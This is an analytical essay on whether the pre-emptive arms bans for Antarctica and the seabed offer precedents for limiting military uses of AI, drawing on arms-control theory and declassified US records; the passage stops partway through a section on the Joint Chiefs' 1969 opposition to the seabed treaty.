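# Can AI Be Kept Out of Military Use the Way Antarctica and the Seabed Were?

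## Banning weapons before they arrive: the idea and the four conditions

A pre-emptive ban is an agreement that forbids a weapon, or a military use of something, before any state has fielded it. For example, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned arms from Antarctica, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, when neither place had any. Analysts usually attribute the treaties' success to four conditions: outsiders could see a breach, the military value was low, few states had the means to put weapons there, and little money was at stake.

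Some proposals about artificial intelligence now apply the same idea. Some people want governments to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Others want to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, to forbid superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), or to cap the computing power used to train the largest models. How far the Antarctic and seabed precedents apply to AI depends on whether the four conditions explain those precedents, and on which conditions each AI proposal meets.

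### Bans, limits and disarmament

Most arms control agreements cover weapons that already exist. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) sorts agreements by the stage of a weapon's life that they affect. Non-proliferation treaties try to stop the underlying technology from spreading. Bans such as those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapon but don't restrict the underlying technology. Limitation treaties such as New START, between the United States and Russia, cap the number a state may hold. Other rules govern only how armies may use a weapon in war.

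Disarmament goes further than a cap because states must destroy weapons they already have. By 2022, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles under international verification. Under a pre-emptive ban, there are no stockpiles to count or destroy, and no branch of the armed forces has built its plans around the weapon. A state gives up the option to acquire the weapon, and may not know how much that option is worth.

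Non-militarization means keeping arms out of a place that has none, while demilitarization means removing arms already there. Denuclearization bans nuclear weapons but not other military activity. Verification is how parties check on each other, by means ranging from satellites to on-site inspectors. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses.

### Places and technologies

A ban that covers a place, such as Antarctica or the seabed, can be simple. The seabed rule concerned where a state could put its nuclear weapons, and every nuclear power went on building them at home. A ban on a technology such as AI reaches into the factories, laboratories and bases of every country that has it, and someone has to define exactly what it covers.

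Lamberth and Scharre list seven pre-emptive regulations that they count as successes. Four apply to places, banning nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, and military bases in Antarctica and on the Moon. The other three apply to technologies: blinding lasers, biological weapons and the use of the environment as a weapon. The biological weapons ban is a poor example of successful pre-emptive regulation, because the Soviet Union was already building its second-generation biological weapons program when it signed the 1972 convention.

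The same two analysts wrote an earlier, longer study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) attributes the success of bans covering new places to low military value and a clear focal point, meaning a line so obvious that rivals can agree on it without much argument. "No gas" is such a line for a technology, but "no AI" is not, because nobody agrees on what counts as AI. The study compares it to nineteenth-century states declaring "no industrialization." States of that period did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and a ban on a particular use of AI would resemble those rules more than the Antarctic Treaty.

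The precedents can still be useful despite this kind of mismatch. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of arms, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that we can also learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

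### The four conditions and how to test them

Observability is how far an outsider can detect a breach from physical signs, without the other side's help. The best evidence of it is an assessment from the time showing that a government's own experts expected to notice cheating early enough to respond. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 British Admiralty judgment that nobody needed inspectors to establish how many warships a rival had or how large their guns were. Observability failed in Iraq, which concealed parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. A treaty's lack of inspections is weaker evidence of observability than it seems, because negotiators may leave them out either when they can see everything or when they do not much care whether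 the other side cheats.

A weapon has low military value when it adds little to what a state can already do by other means. Evidence of this should come from staff studies, budgets and prototypes that predate the treaty, because it is circular to infer that a weapon was worthless from the fact that states gave it up. If generals objected, or asked for exemptions and got them, the condition was in doubt. Legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof each surveyed past attempts at regulation, and on CNAS's reading both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

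The third condition is that few states are capable of fielding the weapon. Testing it means counting the countries that could have done so while the treaty was in force and checking whether they joined. Crootof points out that a ban is hard to call a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. Early firearms show how rivals make restrictions harder to keep. Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but lifted the restriction in 1543, when England went to war with France. Japan, which faced no serious foreign threat, let its firearms dwindle for some 250 years.

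Commercial stakes are absent when no firm or ministry expects to earn much from the activity a ban would restrict. When they are present, there are signs of them in the negotiations, such as exemptions for civilian work or lobbying by industry. Chemical companies, for instance, pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

### Desirability and feasibility

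Lamberth and Scharre group most of the same considerations under two headings. One is desirability, meaning a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Horribleness covers cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and threats to political or strategic stability. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely renounced chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

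Feasibility has four parts: how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it, whether they can verify each other's compliance, and how many states must agree. States can break a rule by accident. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing cities, and restraint lasted until August 1940, when German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states keep to an agreement much more because they fear retaliation in kind than because of its legal status. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

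Verification, military value and the number of states in this scheme match three of the four conditions. The fourth, commercial stakes, has no heading of its own, though Lamberth and Scharre count AI's many civilian uses as an obstacle. The scheme also includes clarity and the ability to comply, which the usual list of four omits. This matters for the historical cases because a treaty that met all four conditions may have lasted mainly because its rule was easy to state and hard to break by mistake.

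### Why inspection does not solve everything

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals do not agree to arm less, when they could often reach the same balance of power for less money. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 percent of its output. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. But a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, so inspection itself must have drawbacks.

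They argue that a visit to check that a base holds no forbidden missiles also shows inspectors how to attack the base. Any deal therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating (transparency) without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage (security).

They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed at once, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Write *S* for what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, *G* for how much better off the cheater would be newly armed than caught and punished, and *δ* for the weight that states give to the future. A deal can then deter secret cheating when

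δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the most the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is exposed, either because the new weapon appears or because the other side detects the attempt first. In an invented example with no discounting, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the deal requires a detection rate of about 22 percent. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to about 63 percent, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

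States can sign a deal without inspections if ordinary intelligence gathering can detect cheating well enough. Otherwise they need inspectors, and the deal survives only if the access needed to deter cheating is less than the access that would endanger the inspected state. If inspections posed no such danger, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

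The inequality also shows that the four conditions are not independent. The lower the weapon's military value, *G*, the less detection a deal needs. If *G* is so small that the right side falls below zero, a deal needs no detection, but then, roughly speaking, the state would not have armed anyway. Coe and Vaynman set that case aside as uninteresting because it requires no agreement. For pre-emptive bans, however, it is the case to worry about, because a treaty against a weapon nobody wanted would look like a perfect success.

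Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence fits their model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, but failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories and planes could quickly be converted to military use. Inspections might have solved this problem, but Britain feared they would expose how depleted its stocks were. In the 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled over a demand for inspections anywhere at any time. They succeeded after American officials proposed intrusive inspection at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases rather than sampling them, but the arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

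Commercial stakes come up only in a footnote. The interwar powers could have made mechanized armies easy to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous. The model does not cover bargains of this kind, which would include a cap on all large-scale AI training.

### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) added the civilian economy to the theory. It argues that nearly all technology is dual-use, so what matters is how a technology is dual-use. The paper measures this with two variables.

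Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical features, whether the military and civilian versions follow different development paths, how states deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It rises as the technology becomes cheaper and gains more uses. States need closer inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspection reveals more secrets when integration is high.

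| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology |
| **Wide use** | Modest prospects, with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the scheme on 24 technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. In the dead zone they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The support for the scheme is uneven, because only two cases fall in the most favorable cell, and for motor vehicles they record no agreement but do not mention any attempt to reach one.

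A technology can also change cells. Around 1970, space technology moved from the best cell to the worst, while long-range rockets moved to a better one. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and the space rockets stood on large open pads. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change for the agreements that followed and say better satellites had little to do with them, whereas Coe and Vaynman had credited the satellites. The two papers share an author, and their disagreement matters for AI. If satellites made the difference, better monitoring tools might rescue an agreement that looks unverifiable today. But if the agreements depended on being able to tell missiles from space rockets, then the banned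 use of AI has to become visibly different from the permitted one.

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about controlling military AI. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones from the outside and to spread through both armed forces and industry, which puts AI in the dead zone. They suggest that states regulate behavior instead of capabilities, though this means reacting only after the damage is done. Their data support their pessimism less directly than their confident wording implies, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and much of military AI is of that type.

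Agreements between adversaries also depend on more than technology. According to a summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman finds in a 2026 book that leadership changes and social unrest can make such agreements possible.

### The timing problem

A weapon that armies do not yet have should be the easiest to ban, because no defense plan depends on it and no officers or contractors have an interest in defending it. But nobody knows what it can do, and a government that suspects the weapon might win a war will want to keep the option open. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the heavy spending on AI by the United States, China and others to its potential to increase a state's power. If governments wait to learn what the weapon is worth, their armed forces may already be using it.

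Poison gas illustrates both stages. European states banned gas-filled projectiles at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had used them in a major war. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters near Ypres, killing or injuring about 6,000 French troops, and argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Both sides hoped gas might break the stalemate, but it did not. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. In the Second World War every major power held chemical weapons, but apart from Japanese attacks in China, they were almost unused on the battlefield.

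CNAS attributes the difference to governments knowing by 1939 that gas would not decide a war. That is plausible, but by then each side also had large stocks and could expect immediate retaliation. We therefore can't tell from this case whether governments held back because they saw little military value in gas or because they were deterred. The case does show that a ban signed early, with a narrow technical definition, failed when the weapon seemed most promising.

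Drafters can avoid part of this difficulty by banning weapons according to their purpose. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness in combat, but it doesn't limit a laser's power or technical design, and armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. The ban has held so far, though it was easier to keep because soldiers gave up little.

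## Antarctica, 1959

The Antarctic Treaty came out of a dispute over who owned the continent. By the 1950s, Britain, France, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile had formally claimed parts of it. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land that points toward South America. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognized nobody else's, but each reserved its rights. The American position went back to 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held that discovering polar land gave no title to it without actual settlement (Muntean, *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, 2025).

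The overlapping claims twice led to armed confrontations. In 1952, at Hope Bay on the Peninsula, Argentine soldiers fired over the heads of a British party unloading supplies. In February 1953, Britain landed 32 Royal Marines on Deception Island to expel an Argentine force. According to The Independent's *Churchill sent frigate to foil 'invasion' of Falkland Islands by two Argentinians*, the force was a navy sergeant and a corporal, who were happy to go home. Both incidents were small, but they set countries friendly to the United States against one another. The United States had already proposed a joint administration of the continent in 1948, but every claimant except Britain and New Zealand immediately rejected it.

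The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide program of scientific observation that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, brought the Soviet Union to Antarctica. Dobransky (2014), in *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*, uses declassified papers to trace the American reaction. When the National Security Council learned in September 1955 that a Soviet expedition was coming, Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, warned that the Soviets would never leave. Australia was more alarmed, because the Soviets planned to work in the sector it claimed. Its ambassador told American officials that Australia could not let territory within aircraft range fall into hostile hands. By February 1958 the Soviet Union had five bases in Antarctica and was setting up a sixth.

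### The American debate of 1958

American officials at first meant to respond with a claim of their own. In *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, Boggs (1957) circulated a draft policy in May 1957 that assumed the United States would make a claim and suggested doing so on January 1, 1959, just after the IGY. A claim would have strengthened the American legal position but would not have removed the Soviet stations. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, had pointed out a month before the draft circulated that only force could keep the Soviets off the continent.

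By January 1958 the State Department was leaning toward an international regime that included the Soviet Union, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted broad American claims and no Soviet voice. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained on January 10 about the money his service was spending at McMurdo, in the sector New Zealand claimed, because he feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot."

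The State Department and the Joint Chiefs met again on January 24. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs were flexible but opposed internationalization, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Burke added that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviets did not. Ambassador Paul Daniels, who was handling Antarctica for the State Department, replied that Washington would have a better chance of watching the Soviets under a joint arrangement.

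Burke also wanted a more careful definition of "demilitarization," because airfields, for example, convert easily to military use. General Eddleman proposed banning purely military uses and calling this "non-militarization," and Daniels agreed that this was probably better. The wording mattered because American expeditions traveled on Navy ships and planes, which a ban on everything military would have excluded. Daniels assured the Chiefs that nobody intended to interfere with such operations.

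In February, the CIA estimate *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) predicted that Moscow would probably refuse to attend a conference if the United States claimed territory first, and would probably attend if it did not. This gave the diplomats a tactical argument against claiming territory first. The State Department's intelligence director also warned that if the West insisted on exceptions to the arms ban, such as for defensive weapons, the Soviets would suspect a plan to bring in troops and would probably stay out.

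The argument reached Eisenhower on March 6. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) show that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had at first sided with the Chiefs. He had changed his mind because most of the other countries would not support excluding the Soviet Union, and because he too saw no way to push it out without force. He now thought a regime that kept the whole area free of military bases would satisfy the legitimate aims of the United States.

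Dulles said everyone agreed there was no likelihood of Antarctica being used militarily in the immediate future, but he was thinking of the next twenty years or more. Nobody had seen much advantage in Alaska when the United States bought it, he argued, and Antarctica too might prove very useful militarily.

Donald Quarles, the acting Secretary of Defense, objected to signing so early. He opposed any agreement with the Soviets that the United States could not enforce, and thought Washington should conclude one only when it intended to enforce it. This objection would rule out nearly every pre-emptive ban. Dulles answered that any expense was perhaps 25 years away. Dulles had the better argument, because by the time one side needs to enforce a ban on bases, the other has found a reason to want a base and may no longer sign.

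Eisenhower approved the new policy, whose first aim was to prevent the military use of Antarctica. In May 1958, he announced in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (Eisenhower, 1958) that the United States was inviting eleven other countries to confer. They were the seven claimants and the four other countries that had done scientific work there during the IGY: Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Representatives of the twelve governments held 60 confidential meetings before the formal conference opened in Washington in October 1959, and all twelve signed the treaty on December 1. The U.S. Senate approved it by 66 votes to 21. Opponents doubted that the Soviets would keep it and regretted that the United States had claimed no land.

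### What the treaty provides

Article I, in the text printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases and fortifications, maneuvers, and the testing of any type of weapon. These are only examples, so the ban also covers military measures that are not listed.

The second paragraph of Article I permits military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, so a Navy plane may fly fuel to a research station. Like the later protocol on blinding lasers, the rule depends on purpose, not hardware. The CIA's estimate had warned that trying to define the purposes for which military equipment could enter would probably lead to long discussions. The drafters avoided this by leaving "peaceful" undefined and giving every government involved the right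 to inspect.

Article IV deals with the land dispute by suspending it:

- No party gives up a claim, or any basis for a claim, by signing.
- No party changes its position on whether to recognize the claims of others.
- Nothing that anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can create, support or weaken a claim.
- Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Before the treaty, if Argentina built a station in the sector Britain claims, Britain had to protest or send a ship, because silence might have lost it the territory. Under Article IV, such a station has no effect on ownership, so Britain can ignore it. The idea came from a Chilean, Julio Escudero, who had suggested that the claimants keep their claims but not enforce them. A treaty that tried to settle sovereignty would probably have failed, as the American proposal did in 1948. Beck notes that some commentators nevertheless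 later called the 1959 treaty a lost opportunity because it left sovereignty unresolved.

Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Nuclear power remains legal. If all the states with a vote under the treaty later join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, its rules also apply in Antarctica. The United States did not want this article at first. Moore (2008) finds that the US had hoped to reserve a right to conduct nuclear tests, and credits the anti-nuclear movement of the time with helping to get the ban included. According to Musto's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019), Argentina's delegation did more than any other to extend the ban to peaceful explosions, such as those used in engineering.

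Article VII gives the right to inspect to the twelve original parties and to any later member that carries out substantial research in Antarctica, such as by setting up a station. Each of these states names observers from among its own citizens and notifies the others. The observers may enter any part of Antarctica at any time. They may inspect all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. States may also survey any area from the air. The host has no right to refuse or delay a visit, and inspections do not go through an international agency.

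Each party must also give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. Sending a military unit without notice therefore breaches the treaty, whatever the unit's purpose. Observers remain under their own country's jurisdiction, so a state that objects to an inspection cannot arrest them.

The treaty applies south of 60 degrees south latitude, including the ice shelves, but Article VI leaves rights on the high seas untouched, so a submarine carrying nuclear missiles may legally pass through the Southern Ocean. Changes to the treaty need the consent of every voting party. After thirty years, any of them could call a review conference. Leaving is harder than under many arms agreements, because a party may give two years' notice of withdrawal only if an amendment approved at such a conference has failed to take effect within two years.

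### Military value

Plenty of evidence from before the treaty suggests Antarctica had little military value. The American policy of 1954 described Antarctica as having "only remote strategic significance." In January 1956 the Joint Chiefs advised against a wide American claim, partly because it might cause disputes over areas of little or no value. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower thought in June 1957 that the United States would probably need no permanent stations after the IGY, and his Secretary of Defense complained about the expense.

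In a 1958 estimate, the intelligence agencies likewise found no evidence of current Soviet military interest in Antarctica beyond the possible military value of scientific data. They judged missile testing, submarine and aircraft bases, and a military communications network all unlikely. In March 1958, when Eisenhower raised the danger of a Soviet base, Burke replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were feasible.

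Some evidence suggests that Antarctica did have military value. The 1957 draft called the waters and land between South America and the Peninsula the most important areas of Antarctica from a purely strategic point of view. Australia took the threat of Soviet aircraft seriously. The strongest evidence is that the United States wanted to keep the option of nuclear testing, since states do not usually ask for exemptions they think worthless. But it gave up that exemption during the negotiations, which suggests that it did not value the option highly.

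Musto attributes the American initiative partly to fear that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica, but the minutes and the intelligence estimate give more support to a fear about the distant future. American officials saw almost no military use for the continent in 1958 and did not trust that judgment to last. The 1954 policy had already noted that new technical developments might greatly increase Antarctica's importance. The condition therefore held, but in a weaker form than "nobody wanted it," because the United States was giving up an option of unknown value to deny the same option to the Soviet Union, which was already there.

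Coe and Vaynman's inequality helps show how much this mattered. In the first version of the earlier invented example, halving the advantage from cheating, *G*, from 40 to 20 reduces the required detection rate to zero. Judging by the evidence from 1958, Antarctica was probably in that range. A treaty might have lasted for some years without inspectors, but inspections guarded against the risk that *G* would rise.

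### Observability and inspection

In 1958, American officials could learn a good deal about Soviet activity in Antarctica from outside. The CIA's estimate gave the number of Soviet bases, reported 94 landings by small exploring parties in the 1956–57 season, and described where the overland expeditions were heading. Presumably much of this was easy to learn because the Soviets were taking part in an international program. A large base would also have been hard to supply in secret, because the continent was difficult to reach even in summer. American planners wanted every station to hold two years of supplies in case a relief expedition failed.

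The purpose of a station was much harder to see, as Burke's remark about airfields implied. Eisenhower expected "a very tough inspection problem." The CIA thought that if the Soviets stayed outside a regime, they would try to conceal anything likely to offend world opinion. The British Admiralty had been more confident about warships in 1932. Only large installations in Antarctica were observable in the strict sense, and everything else depended on verification under Article VII.

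The parties could accept such intrusive inspection because they had nothing in Antarctica to protect. Inspectors who walk through a weather station learn nothing that would help their country attack the Soviet Union or the United States, so the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe barely arose. Signing early helped, because a side that had already placed missiles on the ice would have resisted an open right of inspection that exposed them. The suspension of territorial claims also helped, because no state had recognized territory from which it could turn inspectors away.

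The ban appears to have held. Countries have carried out more than 60 unannounced inspections, 15 of them American, and according to Muntean none found a breach of Article I, though many stations have never had one. The present dispute is over dual-use equipment. Some analysts worry that satellite ground stations and telescopes, particularly at China's growing bases, could serve armed forces. Others reply that inspectors can visit the stations, that poor communications limit what the equipment can do, and that China has installed the same or better elsewhere.

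The dispute over ground stations raises the same problem as Burke's airfield, with newer technology. An inspector can confirm that an antenna exists, and perhaps what it can do, but not who will use its data. The U.S. Coast Guard Academy (2025) lists advancing technology and geopolitics among the trends now challenging the treaty system.

### How many states had the means

In 1958 only the United States and the Soviet Union ran large Antarctic programs, and Robert Murphy of the State Department suspected that the Soviets had lacked the capability to enter the area until recently. About two states could therefore have built the network of missile or bomber bases that worried Dulles. Considerably more could have maintained small garrisons and clashed with each other there. The only recent armed incidents had involved three of these states, Britain, Argentina and Chile.

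The treaty covered both groups because all twelve countries doing Antarctic science during the IGY signed it. The Chiefs' plan would have left out the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most. The CIA expected that the Soviet Union would then probably ignore the regime and carry on. In that case, the ban on military bases would have bound only the United States and its friends.

More countries can operate in Antarctica now than in 1959. China, which was not among the twelve original signatories, is rapidly expanding its capacity there. Newcomers have a reason to join the treaty, because members that do substantial research gain a vote and the right to inspect everyone else. There has been no known breach as the number of capable states has grown, which suggests that having few such states made the treaty easier to negotiate but was not necessary to keep it going. It mattered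 more that every state with the means had joined.

### Minerals and the Madrid Protocol

The 1957 draft found that Antarctica had "little or no present economic value." In January 1956, Eisenhower had asked what the United States would gain from a claim and remarked that extracting any minerals could be expensive. Alan Waterman, the head of the National Science Foundation, could tell him only that very little was known about the continent's resources. The CIA also doubted that economic interests would be important in Soviet decisions.

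Officials had not ruled out mining in Antarctica. Australia told the Americans that it had found some minerals in its sector, and the US Defense Department wanted access to any significant deposits. American policy in 1958 called for uniform rules on any future development of resources, but the treaty contains no rule on minerals. Whaling, the one industry making money in the region, took place at sea, where Article VI preserved existing rights. The parties thus kept arms out without having to stop any existing business.

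The prospect of oil drilling tested this arrangement. Some treaty parties raised the concern at a meeting in 1972. In 1974 President Nixon decided that the United States would seek an agreed international approach to Antarctic minerals and, while talks continued, would oppose any country's attempt to exploit them commercially. His first objective was to keep mining from disrupting the treaty or causing serious international discord. In 1988 the parties agreed on a convention to regulate mining that could eventually have allowed companies to extract minerals commercially.

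The 1988 convention on mining in Antarctica never took effect because France and Australia announced in 1989 that they would not ratify it. The parties replaced it in 1991 with the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

The United States was the last to agree. President George H. W. Bush's administration wanted the mining ban to expire after a set period, but Congress had already passed bills in favor of an indefinite ban, and some senators objected. Under the compromise, the rules for amending the ban change after 50 years. Neither the ban nor the treaty has an end date, but people often mistake this change for the expiry of the ban, or even of the whole treaty, in 2048.

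The prospect of money did not break the freeze, and the parties ended up with a stricter one. That outcome should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. Antarctic extraction remained extremely difficult and expensive, so the money never materialized and no company had wells or mines to lose. The arms ban was also separable from the mining question. A government could want oil without wanting a military base, so the parties could argue about minerals for nearly twenty years without reopening Article I. Interest in minerals persists. A 2022 Russian decree calls for research into the resource potential of the Antarctic subsurface and the surrounding seas, and there are occasional reports of likely prospecting for oil and gas.

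Fishing is a harder test because countries already earn money from it. Since 1982 a separate commission, which decides by consensus, has managed marine life in the Southern Ocean. In 2020 Russia blocked sanctions against one of its vessels that other members accused of illegal fishing. From 2021 it rejected scientific advice and vetoed catch limits in waters that Britain and Argentina had fought over in 1982. Muntean believes Russia wanted to inflame that dispute, so profit may not explain the vetoes. China and Russia have also held up three proposed marine protected areas that all the other members support. No government has asked to relax the ban on arms in return for a deal on fishing.

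## The seabed, 1971

The Seabed Treaty covers a much larger area than the Antarctic Treaty but bans much less. The Antarctic Treaty bans all military measures, while the Seabed Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones, from the ocean floor. It therefore does little more than denuclearize the seabed. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (1970) paired "the militarization of the deep ocean and the denuclearization of the sea-bed" as a single subject in its yearbook.

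The United States has since declassified many of the papers in which its officials argued over the treaty. Judging by these papers, two of the four conditions were weaker than the usual explanation assumes. American officers doubted they could detect a breach, and governments expected to make a lot of money from the seabed.

### What the treaty bans

Article I (NTI, *Seabed Treaty Text*, 1971) forbids states from placing these weapons on or under the seabed more than 12 miles from a coast. It also forbids launching installations and any other structures "specifically designed" for storing, testing or using them, so even an empty missile silo on the ocean floor would breach the treaty. Oil platforms and research stations are allowed because they are not specifically designed for weapons, even though someone could in principle hide one there.

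A state may put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast. Other states may not, except that an ally could do so beneath the coastal state's territorial waters with that state's permission. American diplomats knew about this exception from the start. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), sent in May, told them that the first American draft left the option open to NATO members and that they could confirm this if asked.

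Submarines that carry nuclear missiles remain legal. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), James Leonard, the American delegate in Geneva, explained that a submarine counts as a ship even when anchored to the bottom or resting on it. A nuclear mine anchored to the bottom is illegal, but devices that listen for submarines are legal because they are not weapons of mass destruction.

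Verification is much weaker than in Antarctica, where observers may enter any station without permission. Under Article III, a state may observe what others do on the seabed as long as it does not interfere. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must consult the state responsible. They may then agree on further steps, including an inspection, and a state that remains unsatisfied can go to the UN Security Council. Leonard said nobody gained a right of access to seabed installations, and states did not have to disclose lawful activities. The one exception is that if nobody can identify an object's owner, the state that found it may inspect it after inviting other countries in the region to take part.

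Leaving the treaty is also easier. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

### From a total ban to a weapons ban

In August 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. The General Assembly set up a committee to study the idea, and the military questions went to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. Both superpowers wanted them handled there rather than in the UN's 42-member seabed committee.

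On March 18, 1969, the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty that would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles. It would also have opened every installation there to inspection by any state that allowed the same in return. FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* explains that the draft would have outlawed the devices fixed to the ocean floor that the United States used to track submarines and considered essential to its defense.

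Adrian Fisher gave the American reply on May 15, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Eleventh Meeting* (1969). His main argument was about verification. The seabed covers 135 million square miles, and visibility in the water above it is about ten yards. Under a total ban, states would have to decide whether every object they found had a military purpose, and they would never find most of the small ones. Under a ban on weapons of mass destruction, they would only need to look for large installations and determine whether these held such weapons.

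Fisher then gave the example of submarine detectors. He argued that it was unreasonable to ask a country to give up its own when nobody could verify whether another country had laid them. He added that the United States would not sign a treaty that cast doubt on these systems. Nigeria's delegate had suggested at the same meeting that a general ban could exempt defensive detection devices. That exemption would have met Fisher's objection about detectors, but he still supported banning only weapons of mass destruction.

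A week later Fisher presented an American draft, which the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969) describes article by article. The draft banned only fixed nuclear weapons and other fixed weapons of mass destruction, and the ban began three miles offshore. He pointed out that a three-mile line would put about 2 million more square miles under the ban than a 12-mile line.

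In August, the Soviet Union offered to accept a ban on these weapons alone if the United States accepted 12 miles. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), Washington agreed in September, on conditions that protected its other interests. It would drop the word "fixed" if the negotiating record showed that submarines counted as ships, and accept a "right to verify" if the record showed that this meant only the existing right to observe.

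The two governments presented a joint draft on October 7 and revised it three times to meet objections from other countries. The later versions gave coastal states a part in verification, allowed the use of UN procedures, and restored a review conference that the superpowers had dropped. The General Assembly approved the text on December 7, 1970, by 104 votes to 2.

The two original drafts are useful to compare because the same states considered both for the same place in the same year. The Soviet draft would have meant demilitarization, since it covered listening devices that the United States already had on the seabed and relied on, and it made no progress. The draft that covered only weapons nobody had deployed led to an agreed text in less than five months. This suggests that military value decided the outcome, but listening devices are also harder to find than missile launchers, which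 could also explain the difference.

### The Joint Chiefs' memorandum

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed even the narrow ban. On April 22, 1969, they concluded that a seabed treaty was not in the security interest of the United States and carried "a potential for grave harm." Ware (1969) sent their views to Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, for a National Security Council meeting on April 30.

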